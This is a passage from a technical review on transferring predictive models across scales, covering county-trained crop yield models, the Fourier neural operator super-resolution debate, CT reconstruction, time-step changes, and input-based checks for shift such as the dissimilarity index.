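All the models did badly on the farm when Bueechi and colleagues held out whole years. The best approach differed by crop, and the regional model was often best for barley. The researchers attributed this largely to coincidence, because no model could distinguish between the fields reliably. A small gap between the transferred model and the target-trained one is encouraging only if the target-trained model predicts well.

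### FARM: county labels drawn on a fine grid

Nejadshamsi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FARM*, predicted canola yields within fields in the Canadian Prairies. They took Prithvi-EO-2.0, an IBM and NASA neural network already trained on satellite images from around the world, and trained it further on 6,079 image tiles, each combining monthly images from May to September.

The training yields were county averages, interpolated smoothly between counties to give every 30-metre pixel a value. The labels therefore have a resolution of 30 metres but the support of a county. They contain gradual regional changes in yield but no information about which corner of a field is wet or stony.

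The model's R² was 0.81 on held-out growing seasons. Although Nejadshamsi and colleagues present this as accuracy within fields, it measures accuracy at the county level, much like the 0.80 for US corn counties, because the test labels, like the training labels, were interpolated county averages.

The researchers then tested the model against harvester measurements at 10-metre resolution, taken from a limited number of fields between 2013 and 2024. Applied directly, the model scored 0.508. That is substantial for a model trained only on county yields, but the score combines differences between fields and years with differences within a field. For this test the researchers also enlarged the images to 5-metre pixels to fit the network, so the change in labels may not account for the whole drop from 0.81.

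Further training on some of the 10-metre yields raised R² to 0.768 and cut the root mean squared error from 0.921 to 0.628, in standardised units. Nejadshamsi and colleagues do not report how many fields they used or how they divided them between training and testing. If pixels from one field appeared in both groups, the test results overstate the improvement, because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Miranda and colleagues kept all the pixels of a field in the same group for this reason.

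As a yardstick, Nejadshamsi and colleagues trained the same network on the 10-metre yields alone. Its R² was 0.675, and they conclude that starting with county labels works better. But its root mean squared error was 0.557, lower than the 0.628 of the model that started with county labels. On the same test data in the same units, the model with the smaller squared error must have the higher R², so the two models must have been scored on different test pixels or in different units.

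The scores before and after further training both imply a variance of about 1.7 in the test yields, compared with about 0.95 for the network trained on 10-metre yields alone. The rise from 0.508 to 0.768 is therefore plausibly a like-for-like comparison, but the study has no usable baseline for measuring the loss from the transfer itself.

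## Models run on another grid, image size or sampling rate: separating new detail from new sampling

The census and county models learned from averages. Many scientific models learn from samples instead, because each value on a simulation grid usually describes a single point. Refining such a grid places the points closer together and captures features that used to fall between them. A model can fail because of the new sampling, the new detail or both. A better-designed network may handle the new sampling, but it can't have learned detail that was missing from its training data.

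### Networks that accept any grid

A neural operator is a neural network that turns one function into another, where a function means a quantity with a value at every point of an area. For example, the input might be how easily water seeps through the ground at each spot, and the output the water pressure at each spot. Conventional solvers calculate the pressure from physical equations, which takes much longer as the grid gets finer. Engineers could avoid most of that computing time by training a network on coarse solutions, which are quick to compute, and running it on a fine grid. Researchers call this zero-shot super-resolution, and in the terms used so far it is a scale transfer from a coarse training level to a fine target level.

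The best-known neural operator is the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) introduced. Each of its layers works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform splits the field into waves of different frequencies. The frequency is the number of complete waves that fit across the area.
2. The layer drops the waves above a chosen frequency and multiplies the others by learned weights.
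3. An inverse transform turns the waves back into values at the grid points.
4. The layer adds a simple transformation of the original values and applies a nonlinear function at each point.

The network's weights apply to waves rather than grid points, so the same network runs on a grid of any size. The 2020 paper found that the error on a standard problem, Darcy flow (steady seepage through porous ground), did not change with resolution. This alone does not show that a network trained on one grid works on another, because networks retrained at each resolution could also have a constant error.

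Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, distinguish discretization invariance from accuracy at points where the training data contained no answers, two properties that people often confuse. A network is discretization invariant if its output converges as the input grid gets finer, but that output can still be wrong at those points.

### What a grid can carry

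A grid with N evenly spaced points across an area can represent waves up to frequency N/2, known as the Nyquist limit. When sampled on that grid, faster waves appear as slower waves that are not in the original signal, which is called aliasing.

A grid of eight points can represent waves of up to four cycles across the area. A wave with seven cycles has the heights 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71 at those points, exactly the same as a wave with one cycle. Anyone who has only these eight values will see the slower wave. A grid of 16 points can represent up to eight cycles, so the two waves look different on it.

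Averaging shrinks the false wave but doesn't remove it. If each of the eight values were an average over an eighth of the area, the seven-cycle wave would still appear as a one-cycle wave, with about 14% of the original's height.

A network can also create aliases from an input that has none. Suppose a layer squares a wave of three cycles. The result contains a wave of six cycles, because cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2. A 16-point grid represents six cycles correctly, but on the eight-point grid they appear as two. The same weights and the same input therefore give different outputs on the two grids, even though the finer grid adds no new detail to the input. The nonlinear functions used in real networks also create higher frequencies. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a practical guide, warns that training on a coarse grid can make a network depend on these false waves, which change with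 the grid.

### Changing the sampling and the detail separately

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, designed experiments to tell the two changes apart. They trained FNOs on three standard problems:

| Problem | What it describes | Grid points per side |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy | Steady seepage through porous ground | 16, 32, 64, 128 |
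| Burgers | A one-dimensional flow that forms steep fronts | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Navier–Stokes | Turbulent flow in two dimensions | 64, 128, 255, 510 |

The first experiment changed only the sampling. For the Darcy problem, they removed all waves above frequency 8 and then put the data on each of the four grids, all of which are fine enough to represent the remaining waves. They trained one network per grid and tested it on every grid. Errors rose on grids a network had not been trained on, and the networks produced waves above frequency 8, although neither the training data nor the test data had any. The other two problems showed the same pattern.

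The second experiment kept the Darcy grid at 128 points per side and changed only the detail, with the highest frequency in the data set to 8, 16, 32 or 64. Networks trained on smooth data got the finer waves wrong when the test data included them. Networks trained on detailed data also did badly on smoother data, because they added fine waves that the true data did not contain.

In the third experiment, both the detail and the sampling changed, as they do in ordinary use. Sakarvadia and colleagues made the coarser grids by keeping every second, fourth or eighth point. They report that losses varied across test grids by factors of about 1 for Darcy, 2 for Burgers and 10 for Navier–Stokes. A factor of 1 would mean no variation, but their detailed figures for Darcy, averaged over three training runs, differ by factors of about 3 to 7. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 10,000.

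| Trained on | Tested on 16 | Tested on 32 | Tested on 64 | Tested on 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The baseline in each column is the network trained on the grid it is tested on. On the finest grid, that network had an error of 2.7, while the one trained on 64 points had more than twice that error and the one trained on 16 points more than seven times. Moving from fine to coarse was hardly safer. On the 16-point grid, the network trained on 128 points had five times the error of the network trained on 16. Small moves between fairly fine grids raised the error much less. For example, on the 64-point grid, the network trained on 32 points had an error of 3.8, against 2.7 for the one trained on 64.

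For turbulent flow, a Fourier neural operator (FNO) predicts each time step from the previous one, then uses that prediction as the next input. False fine-scale patterns therefore built up over time when a network trained on 255 points was run on 510.

How the researchers coarsened the Darcy data made little difference. The networks got the high frequencies wrong on finer grids whether the coarse data came from dropping points, averaging or interpolating. DeepONet, another neural operator, failed the same tests, although its designers never claimed it could pass them.

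### How much was a software fault?

*Fourier Neural Operators Explained* disputes these results. It traces obvious stripes in some of the published predictions to a bug in the software's inverse Fourier transform. The bug appeared on certain graphics cards, mainly with grids whose size is a power of two.

According to the guide, the networks also kept slightly too many frequencies for the coarse training grid, which left little room for the higher ones that nonlinear steps create. They lacked padding too, a margin around the area that helps when opposite edges don't match. With all this corrected, a Darcy network trained on 16 points per side produced clean maps at 128. The guide shows the improvement in example maps but gives no error figures for it, and notes that discrepancies at high frequencies remain.

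Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated part of their work on six kinds of hardware, from an AMD processor to an Apple laptop chip. Errors varied widely between machines, but on every machine the predictions of the network trained on 16 points departed from the truth above frequency 8, the limit of its training grid.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Stripes and other false waves come partly from bugs and settings, so better software can remove them. A change of sampling may therefore harm a well-configured network less than the first experiment suggests. But better software can't recover missing detail from the 16-point data, because those data don't determine the waves above frequency 8. Even a clean map may get those waves wrong.

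### Two remedies that fell short

One proposed remedy is to penalise the network during training when its output violates the physical equations. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave this penalty 10%, 25% or 50% of the weight in training. Every version had a higher test error than a network trained on data alone, and the error increased with the weight of the penalty.

Sakarvadia and colleagues appear to have applied the equations on the training grid, which may not be the best use of them. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* recommends checking the equations on a finer grid than the one that supplies the training solutions, which adds information that the coarse data lack. The result from Sakarvadia and colleagues is therefore good evidence against applying the equations on the training grid, but weaker evidence against applying them on a finer one.

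The second remedy is to limit the frequencies that a network handles. A convolutional neural operator resizes each input to its training grid, runs on that grid, and resizes the output back. CROP, a method from *Discretization-Invariance?* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), likewise converts data of any resolution to a fixed-size representation.

In the tests, the convolutional operator avoided false waves, but its output contained almost nothing above its fixed frequency limit. CROP fitted the low frequencies well and the high ones poorly. Whether this weakness at high frequencies matters depends on the data. For Darcy, both models had larger average errors than an ordinary FNO. For Navier–Stokes, where most of the energy is at low frequencies, both had smaller average errors than the ordinary FNO and even than networks trained on several grids. A band-limited model can therefore be a reasonable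 choice for predicting the broad pattern of a flow, but not its small eddies.

### Training on several grids

Including several resolutions in the training data worked most reliably. Training on two grids improved accuracy on those two but not consistently on the others, while training on equal shares of data from all four improved it on every grid.

Most of the training examples can be coarse. Sakarvadia and colleagues print the shares in their cheapest mixture as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to more than one. The dataset sizes for Darcy and Navier–Stokes fit 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, from coarsest to finest. Networks trained on this mixture remained competitive on all the test grids, and they were cheaper than networks trained only on the finest grid:

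| Problem | Data, finest grid only | Data, mixture | Training time, finest grid only | Training time, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 0.54 GB | 0.02 GB | 0.33 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Burgers | 0.34 GB | 0.005 GB | 6.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.96 GB | 0.04 GB | 21.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

The time saved was large for two problems and negligible for the Burgers problem, whose one-dimensional data were already small. DeepONet also improved with mixed training, but it needed a more even mixture.

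Both sides of the dispute recommend mixed training. The guide objects that other researchers had already established it, so it is not evidence that neural operators fail. Subedi and Tewari note that it abandons the original aim, since the network now sees fine data during training. This is usually acceptable for simulations, because anyone with a solver can compute a few fine solutions, but a population mapper can't get census counts for a few 100-metre cells as easily.

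Some modellers train on a mix of coarse grids only. *Multiresolution Sobolev Trained Fourier Neural Operator for Cross-Resolution Surrogate Modelling* (2026) trains FNOs for underground flow on several lower resolutions and applies them to higher ones. Mixing grids can make a network less dependent on one spacing, but it adds no examples of the finest detail, and the results with pairs of grids suggest that the network may still be inaccurate on a grid outside the mix.

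### When no method can succeed

Subedi and Tewari prove that in some problems a coarse grid allows perfect learning and yet leaves every method badly wrong on a finer one. Their inputs are functions v on the interval from 0 to 1, with values between a and 1, where a is positive. The output at position y is

s(y) × ∫ x v(x) dx

The integral runs from 0 to 1 and gives a single number for each input. The factor s(y) is +1 or −1 at each grid point, in a pattern that is the same for all inputs. The network has to learn this pattern. Its training outputs come from a coarse grid of N points, and the test uses a grid of mN points that includes the coarse ones.

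After one training example, a model can get every prediction on the coarse grid exactly right, because dividing the example's output at each point by the integral gives the sign at that point.

At the new points, the training data look the same whichever sign is true. Write q for the integral and p for the prediction, so that the truth is q or −q. The average squared error over the two possibilities is

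((p − q)² + (p + q)²)/2 = p² + q²

which is at least q², whatever the method predicts. Since v is never below a, the integral is at least a times the integral of x, or a/2. The expected error at each new point is therefore at least a²/4. New points make up a share 1 − 1/m of the fine grid, so the error over the whole grid is at least

(a²/4) × (1 − 1/m)

This error is an average over all possible sign patterns, so for any method, at least one pattern produces an error at least that large. More training examples do not help, because they all come from the same coarse points.

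With a = 1 and m = 4, the integral is 0.5 and every output is 0.5 or −0.5. Three-quarters of the points are new, and their average error is at least 0.25, so the average error over all points is at least 0.1875. Predicting zero everywhere would give an average error of 0.25. All of the improvement comes from the quarter of the points on the training grid.

(The published theorem claims slightly more than its proof delivers. It says that a single operator defeats every method, when the proof shows that every method has some operator that defeats it. It also restricts only the size of v, but the proof needs v to keep the same sign, because otherwise the integral could be zero and there would be nothing to get wrong.)

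Subedi and Tewari trained a Fourier neural operator (FNO) on a random sign pattern at 128 points. Its relative error was 0.007 on that grid, 0.96 at 256 points and 1.23 at 512. Predicting zero everywhere gives a relative error of 1, so at 512 points the network did worse than that. A prediction that was exact at the 128 training points and zero elsewhere would have had an error of 0.71 at 256 points and 0.87 at 512.

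Few physical quantities flip sign at random from one point to the next. A more realistic test used the Burgers equation without friction, in which smooth waves steepen into abrupt jumps. The relative error rose from 0.06 at the training resolution of 128 points to 0.16 at 256 and 0.20 at 512, with the largest errors near the jumps. No network was trained at 512 points for comparison, so part of the rise may come from the task being harder.

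### When smoothness makes the transfer work

The impossible case requires outputs that can vary arbitrarily between grid points. If the outputs change gradually, their values at the grid points limit their values in between. Subedi and Tewari assume Hölder continuity, which requires that the outputs at two points a distance t apart differ by at most c × t^α, where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is a limit on the slope.

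If both the true outputs and the network's predictions meet the condition, then on uniform grids

fine-grid error ≤ 2 × coarse-grid error + 8c² × (√d/N)^(2α)

where N is the number of training points per side, d is the number of dimensions, and the errors are mean squared errors. In one dimension, with c = 1 and 128 training points, the last term is 0.0005 when α is 1. For rougher outputs with α = ½, it is 0.06.

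The bound does not contain m, so a sufficiently fine training grid protects against any further refinement, but one that is too coarse causes problems even with a modest refinement. Many physical problems meet the bound's condition, including Darcy flow under standard conditions, at least away from the edges of the area. Population density does not, because it can fall from hundreds of people per hectare to none between a tower block and a park, so c would have to be enormous.

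The condition on the network's own predictions is easy to overlook. An FNO's output is normally continuous, but heavy weights on fast waves can make c very large.

*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The error on finer grids can be made arbitrarily small if the network is flexible enough and its training is nearly optimal on a fine enough grid. In practice, it is hard to know how fine the training grid must be.

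Hauck and Zhang (2025) located that point for one problem in *Discretization-independent operator learning for partial differential equations*. The problem is a two-dimensional equation in which the value at each location depends on values far away. They trained their own kind of neural operator on grids of various sizes. The errors below are relative and averaged over eight training runs.

| Training points per side | Error on the training grid | Error on a grid of 82 points per side |
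|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.9% | 259,088% |
| 13 | 7.9% | 1,467% |
| 18 | 8.5% | 20.4% |
| 23 | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| 28 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 38 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| 82 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The network trained on an eight-point grid had the best score on its own grid but was by far the worst on the finest one. A modeller who selected the training grid by that score would have chosen eight points, much as the Thai poultry scores would have led to choosing districts. Networks trained on grids of about 28 points or more performed almost as well on the target grid as a network trained on it.

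Training on a fine grid did not prevent large errors on a very coarse one. On the eight-point grid, the network trained on 82 points had an error of 166.5%, compared with 6.9% for the network trained on eight points. A likely reason is that this kind of network calculates integrals by adding up values at grid points, which is inaccurate when there are few points.

The threshold for neural operators depends on the problem. In *A Fourier Neural Operator for Accelerated Discretization-Invariant Solutions* (2026), which predicts how light spreads through a material, an FNO trained on 32 points per side became much less accurate on finer grids, even though that training grid would have met Hauck and Zhang's threshold. An FNO trained on 128 points per side had an error of at most 0.63% on every grid tested.

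### What the favourable results tested

Several successful transfers are narrower than the phrase "super-resolution" suggests. *Operator learning regularization for macroscopic permeability prediction in dual-scale flow problem* (2024) trained a network on grids with 64 points per side and ran it on grids with 128. The largest error rose only from 0.0913 to 0.0971. But the network was tested on permeability, which measures how easily fluid passes through a whole sample of material, and errors in fine detail can cancel over the sample. The result is reassuring for an engineer who needs only the permeability, but it is little evidence that the network would predict the flow accurately at any one point.

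*Physics-informed Neural Operators for Predicting 3D Electromagnetic Fields Transformed by Metasurfaces* (2025) ran an FNO on a grid four times finer in each direction. The output looked consistent with the same network's prediction on the training grid. This comparison is useful for finding stripes and other artefacts, but it cannot show that the added detail is correct, because it uses another prediction rather than a fine solution of the equations.

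Weather is a harder test. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Operators at Zero-Shot Weather Downscaling* (2024) tested networks on producing weather fields on grids 8 and 15 times finer than their inputs, including winds on a 2-kilometre grid. Neural operators did worse than two other kinds of image network, even at resolutions that none of them had been trained on. The paper calls this surprising, because neural operators had done well at finer resolutions when imitating simulations. One plausible explanation is that local winds depend on hills and coastlines that barely show in the coarse fields. Being able to run on any grid gave the neural operators no advantage in supplying that information.

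### Image size and pixel size

Changing the number of pixels in an image changes the apparent size of every object in it, even if it adds no detail. Hugo Touvron and colleagues described a well-known example in 2019. Photo classifiers are usually trained on enlarged, randomly chosen parts of each picture, so objects look bigger in training than in testing. The researchers improved accuracy by using larger images for testing than for training, or by briefly retraining the network at the test size.

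In satellite images and microscope slides, a pixel also has a physical size. A filter three pixels wide covers 30 metres of ground with 10-metre pixels, but 90 metres with 30-metre pixels. Resizing the coarser image to 10-metre pixels restores the filter's width on the ground, but cannot recover details, such as a hedge, that the larger pixels blurred away.

A test can easily cover only the change of size, as a medical study illustrates. Computed tomography (CT) reconstructs a slice through the body from X-ray views taken at many angles. Taking fewer views reduces radiation but makes the reconstruction harder. *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural operator called CTO, whose filters have a fixed physical width instead of a fixed number of pixels.

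The researchers trained CTO to produce images of 256 by 256 pixels and then ran its second stage at 512 by 512. It beat an otherwise similar conventional network by 3 decibels, which corresponds to about half the squared error. However, they made the reference images for this test by interpolating the true images to 512 pixels, so the references contained no finer anatomy than the training images.

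This is a fair test of new sampling, and CTO's filters seem to have worked. But the test provides no evidence that CTO can reveal a small lesion that isn't visible in the coarser images. A natural baseline would be to run the network at 256 pixels and enlarge the finished image, which should do well against references made the same way.

Datta and colleagues also varied the number of X-ray views, which changes the information a network receives. Two existing networks, RegFormer and LEARN, did very badly when given fewer views than in training. The table gives image quality in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth.

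| Network | Views in training | 18 views | 36 views | 72 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegFormer | 72 | 5.0 | 24.6 | 35.1 |
| RegFormer | 9, 18, 36 and 72 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| LEARN | 72 | 4.2 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| LEARN | 9, 18, 36 and 72 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 29.9 |
| CTO | 9, 18, 36 and 72 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 37.9 |

Mixed training rescued both networks at 18 views, but it lowered RegFormer's score at 72 views by 4.7 decibels, roughly tripling its squared error. A clinic that always takes 72 views would do better with the specialised RegFormer than with the mixed one. CTO did better than either version of RegFormer, but the comparison doesn't include a CTO trained only on 72 views, so the effect of mixing on CTO at 72 views is unclear.

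CTO also kept its lead when the researchers trained all the networks on 72 views and tested them on 144, beating the others by 2.8 to 3.5 decibels. Those figures show how the networks compare in the new setting, but not how much the change reduced CTO's performance. Measuring that would require comparing it with a CTO trained on 144 views.

### Time steps

A time series is a one-dimensional grid, and changing its time step can go wrong in the same two ways. Suppose a river in dry weather loses 10% of its flow each day. A model fitted to daily data learns to multiply the current flow by 0.9 at each step. If someone runs it on hourly data without conversion, it multiplies by 0.9 every hour and predicts that 92% of the flow will disappear in a day. The correct hourly factor is the 24th root of 0.9, or about 0.9956, because the relation between one value and the next depends on the time step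 even though the river's behavior is the same.

Cycles cause a similar problem. A forecasting network trained on hourly data may rely on the value 24 steps back, which comes from the same time the day before. In quarter-hourly data, that value is only six hours old, so the network will forecast noon using the value from 6 a.m. instead of the one from noon the day before.

Both errors come from the sampling, so an analyst who knows the time step can correct them. Detail within the day is harder to recover. The rain gauge described earlier recorded 12 millimetres in one hour and none for the rest of the day. If the soil can absorb 5 millimetres an hour, 7 millimetres run off into the river. If the same 12 millimetres fell as drizzle over the whole day, none would run off. The daily totals are identical, so if the two kinds of day are equally common, a model fitted to daily totals learns to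 predict 3.5 millimetres of runoff for both. Converting the model to hourly steps does not recover the soil's limit of 5 millimetres an hour.

In 2021, Martin Gauch and colleagues used a mixed-resolution approach to predict river flow. They trained one network to predict both daily and hourly flow in 516 basins across the United States, rather than running a daily model at hourly steps. The network's input has coarse time steps for the distant past and fine ones for the recent past, which reduces computation while preserving recent cloudbursts.

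Forecasting foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unrelated series, usually learn from hourly, daily and monthly data together. Their accuracy at one of those time steps therefore doesn't measure how well they transfer to a time step they weren't trained on. Testing that would require leaving one time step out of the training data and comparing the network's accuracy at that step with that of a network whose training included it.

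## Detecting the shift from inputs alone

An analyst can compare a model's inputs at the two levels before anyone has measured outcomes at the target level. The comparison shows whether the model will receive unfamiliar inputs, but not whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The checks below run roughly from least to most effort.

A small invented dataset illustrates three of them: the comparison of units, the comparison of spread and range, and the dissimilarity index. A model has learned from five districts that use 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 bags of fertiliser per hectare and get 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800 millimetres of rain a year, in that order, so wetter districts use more fertiliser. The modeller wants predictions for five farms:

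| Farm | Fertiliser | Rainfall, as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50 |
| B | 3 | 60 |
| C | 6 | 40 |
| D | 7 | 80 |
| E | 1 | 70 |

### Units and definitions

The first check is whether each variable has the same unit, definition and aggregation method at both levels. The documentation should settle this, and comparing the means is a quick test of whether the documentation is right. Average fertiliser use is 4 bags in both files, but average rainfall is 600 in the district file and 60 in the farm file, so the farm file evidently uses centimetres.

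This works because averaging barely changes a mean. In *S-maup*, Duque, Laniado and Polo (2018) merged neighbouring areas on thousands of simulated maps and compared the means before and after. The difference was statistically significant in at most 0.12% of cases. A large gap between the means therefore usually has another cause, such as different units, different weights, or a total in one file and an average in the other. If the farms cover whole districts, the analyst can also average the farm inputs within each district and compare the results with the training data district by district.

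Category codes need the same care. If soil type 3 means clay in one file and sand in the other, the predictions will be wrong even though the ranges match.

The outcome must also be defined the same way in the training and target data, which the analyst can check without any outcome data. In *Watching Trade from Space*, Jung (2026) trained models to predict the sea trade of ports from radar images, night-time lights and port characteristics. The American data counted cargo clearing customs, while the European data counted all cargo crossing the quay, including domestic cargo. Models trained on one continent and applied to the other ranked ports fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.62, but their R² values were −80 and −32. Adding one constant to all the predictions raised both R² values to about 0.3, so someone who saw only the original values might have discarded a useful model.

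### Spread and range

For the second check, the analyst takes each input separately. They divide the input's standard deviation among target units by its standard deviation among training units, and count the target units whose values fall outside the training range.

After conversion to millimetres, rainfall has a standard deviation of 158 millimetres among both the farms and the districts, and no farm is outside the training range. Fertiliser use has a standard deviation of 2.45 bags among farms and 1.58 among districts, a ratio of 1.5. Two of the five farms, D and E, are outside the training range of 2 to 6 bags. For normally distributed inputs, the reweighting described earlier also fails when this ratio is above about 1.4.

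South African census data show how large the problem can realistically be. Duque and colleagues published the spread and range of average schooling and work experience for 206 municipalities, 52 districts and nine provinces. The last two columns below give estimates of how many municipalities would lie outside the range of the training data if a model were trained on the coarser units, assuming municipal averages are roughly normally distributed.

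| Input, in years | Standard deviation: municipalities | Districts | Provinces | Municipalities outside district range | Municipalities outside province range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 12% | 44% |
| Work experience | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 11% | 46% |

On each input, a model trained on districts would have to extrapolate for about one municipality in nine, and a model trained on provinces for nearly half. Both shares would be higher for individual workers, who vary more than municipal averages.

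One odd district can set the minimum or maximum and make the training range misleadingly wide, so the count is worth repeating with the 1st and 99th percentiles. The check also misses gaps inside the range and unusual combinations of inputs. Farm C passes on both inputs, but it combines the highest fertiliser use in the training data with the lowest rainfall, which no district does.

### A classifier that tells the levels apart

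One way to look at all the inputs together is to see whether a classifier can distinguish the two levels. David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab set out this test, the classifier two-sample test, in 2017:

1. Take equal numbers of training units and target units, and label each with its level.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the level from the inputs.
3. Measure how often it is right on the other half.

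If the inputs have the same distribution at both levels, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy on n held-out units will be close to 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). With 400 units, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Five districts are too few for this test, but we can work out its result for the earlier invented country, where fertiliser use had a variance of 1.09 among district averages and 10 among farms. The best possible rule calls a unit a district if its fertiliser use is within 1.65 bags of the national average, and a farm otherwise. It is right 74% of the time. For models that answer yes or no according to whether fertiliser use exceeds some threshold, the term D/2 in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues is twice this accuracy minus one, or 0.49, which makes the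 bound very weak.

The choice of classifier matters more here than in most uses of the test, because averaging typically changes the spread of the inputs but not their mean. Logistic regression, the usual simple choice, would stay near 50% accuracy in this example, where only the spread differs. A random forest or boosted trees would detect the difference.

If cells from one district appear in both halves, the classifier can recognise the place instead of the level, and the standard error is too small because neighbouring units are not independent. Keeping each district and its cells in the same half avoids the first problem and reduces the second. With very large samples, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the accuracy is more informative than the p-value.

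### The dissimilarity index

A classifier gives one verdict on the whole transfer. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a score for each target unit, the dissimilarity index:

index = distance to the nearest training unit / average distance between training units

To calculate the distance between two units, the analyst divides their difference in each input by that input's standard deviation in the training data, then multiplies the result by the input's importance in the trained model. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared results. An index of 0 means some training unit has the same inputs, and an index of 1 means the nearest training unit is as far away as two training units typically are from each other.

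The area of applicability consists of the target units whose index is below a threshold set by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the training units into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. For each training unit, the analyst calculates the index using only units from other folds. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) uses the same rule to decide where in the Carpathians its forest model applies.

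In the small example, suppose both inputs are equally important and each district is its own fold. Each district differs from its nearest neighbour by one bag and 100 millimetres, so all five have an index of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5. Farm C's nearest district has 4 bags and 600 millimetres. The differences of 2 bags and 200 millimetres are each 1.26 standard deviations, so the distance is 1.79. The average distance between districts is also 1.79, so farm C's index is 1.

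| Farm | Fertiliser | Rainfall (mm) | Within both ranges | Index | Within area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 500 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 600 | Yes | 0.35 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 400 | Yes | 1.00 | No |
| D | 7 | 800 | No | 0.35 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 700 | No | 1.00 | No |

Farm C passes the range check and fails this one. Farm D does the opposite, because it is only slightly beyond the wettest district.

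Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. Inside the area of applicability, the true error was on average close to the cross-validation error. Outside the area, it was much higher. In one task, the cross-validation estimate of the root mean squared error was 0.08, while the true value was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. Disagreement among the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

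Whether a unit is inside the area depends on choices unrelated to that unit, such as how the training data are split into folds. In another of their examples, the training data came in tight clusters. Random folds gave a low error estimate and a small area, because nearly every training point had a close neighbour in another fold. Folds made of whole clusters gave about twice the estimated error and a much larger area. Each error estimate was roughly right for its own area, so a map of the area means little without its error estimate.

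Meyer and Pebesma (2020) list other weaknesses in an earlier draft, which set the threshold at the 95th percentile. Taking the logarithm of an input hardly affects a random forest but can greatly change the distances, and therefore the area. A high index also doesn't guarantee a large error, since the model may happen to extrapolate well.

A change of level adds two problems that these simulations did not cover. An input flattened by averaging may have little influence on the model and so get little weight in the index, even if it varies enormously among target units. More seriously, the method assumes that the cross-validation error applies inside the area, but that error was measured on coarse units. In the earlier example of a country with equally good soil, a farm with the same inputs as a district has an index of 0, but its expected squared error is a hundred times the district's.

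### How well the scores predict error

The index can also provide an error estimate for each unit. The free software package described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve relating the cross-validation errors of training units to their index values, then uses it to estimate the error for each target unit. In the 972 simulations, such estimates accounted for an average of only 21% of the variation in the true error.

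Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, blame part of this on using a single nearest neighbour. A target unit close to one isolated training unit gets the same index as a unit with dozens of training units at that distance. They propose counting the training units within the threshold distance. In their map of South American plant diversity, parts of the western Amazon had a low index but very few similar training points.

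They compared both scores with the true error in two simulations, grouping units with similar scores. When training points were spread at random, error estimates based on the index had an R² of 0.57, and those based on the count had an R² of 0.74. When the points were clustered, the figures were 0.40 and 0.71. The count is probably the better score, but it still greatly overestimated the error in some areas. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) recommends it as a diagnostic, not as a general measure of difficulty, because it depends on the importance a particular model gives to each input.

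In these simulations the inputs determined the outcome exactly, so unfamiliar inputs were the main source of error. In real data, unfamiliar inputs are a weaker guide to error. Jung split the American ports in half at random 60 times and compared the dissimilarity index of the held-out ports with the model's errors. The rank correlation was positive in 56 of the 60 splits but averaged only 0.25. Ports with a high index are therefore riskier as a group, but the correlation is far too weak to predict the error for any one port.

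In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon and applied models to a region without training data. Every kind of cross-validation they tried was too optimistic for the whole region, but the estimates were closer to the truth within the area of applicability.

All of these studies tested a model in new places at the level of aggregation it was trained on. Their results suggest that the scores can find unfamiliar inputs, but the studies' thresholds and error curves may not hold when the level changes.

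### Statistics made for aggregation

Geographers and statisticians have also designed measures specifically for aggregation. These measures show how much averaging changes a variable, without using a prediction model.

The criterion for spatial aggregation error (CAGE), from Bradley and colleagues, starts by describing a variable as a sum of fixed map patterns, each multiplied by a random weight. Write φⱼ for the patterns and λⱼ for the variances of their weights. For one coarse unit,

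CAGE = average over the unit's points of Σ λⱼ × (φⱼ at the point − average of φⱼ over the unit)²

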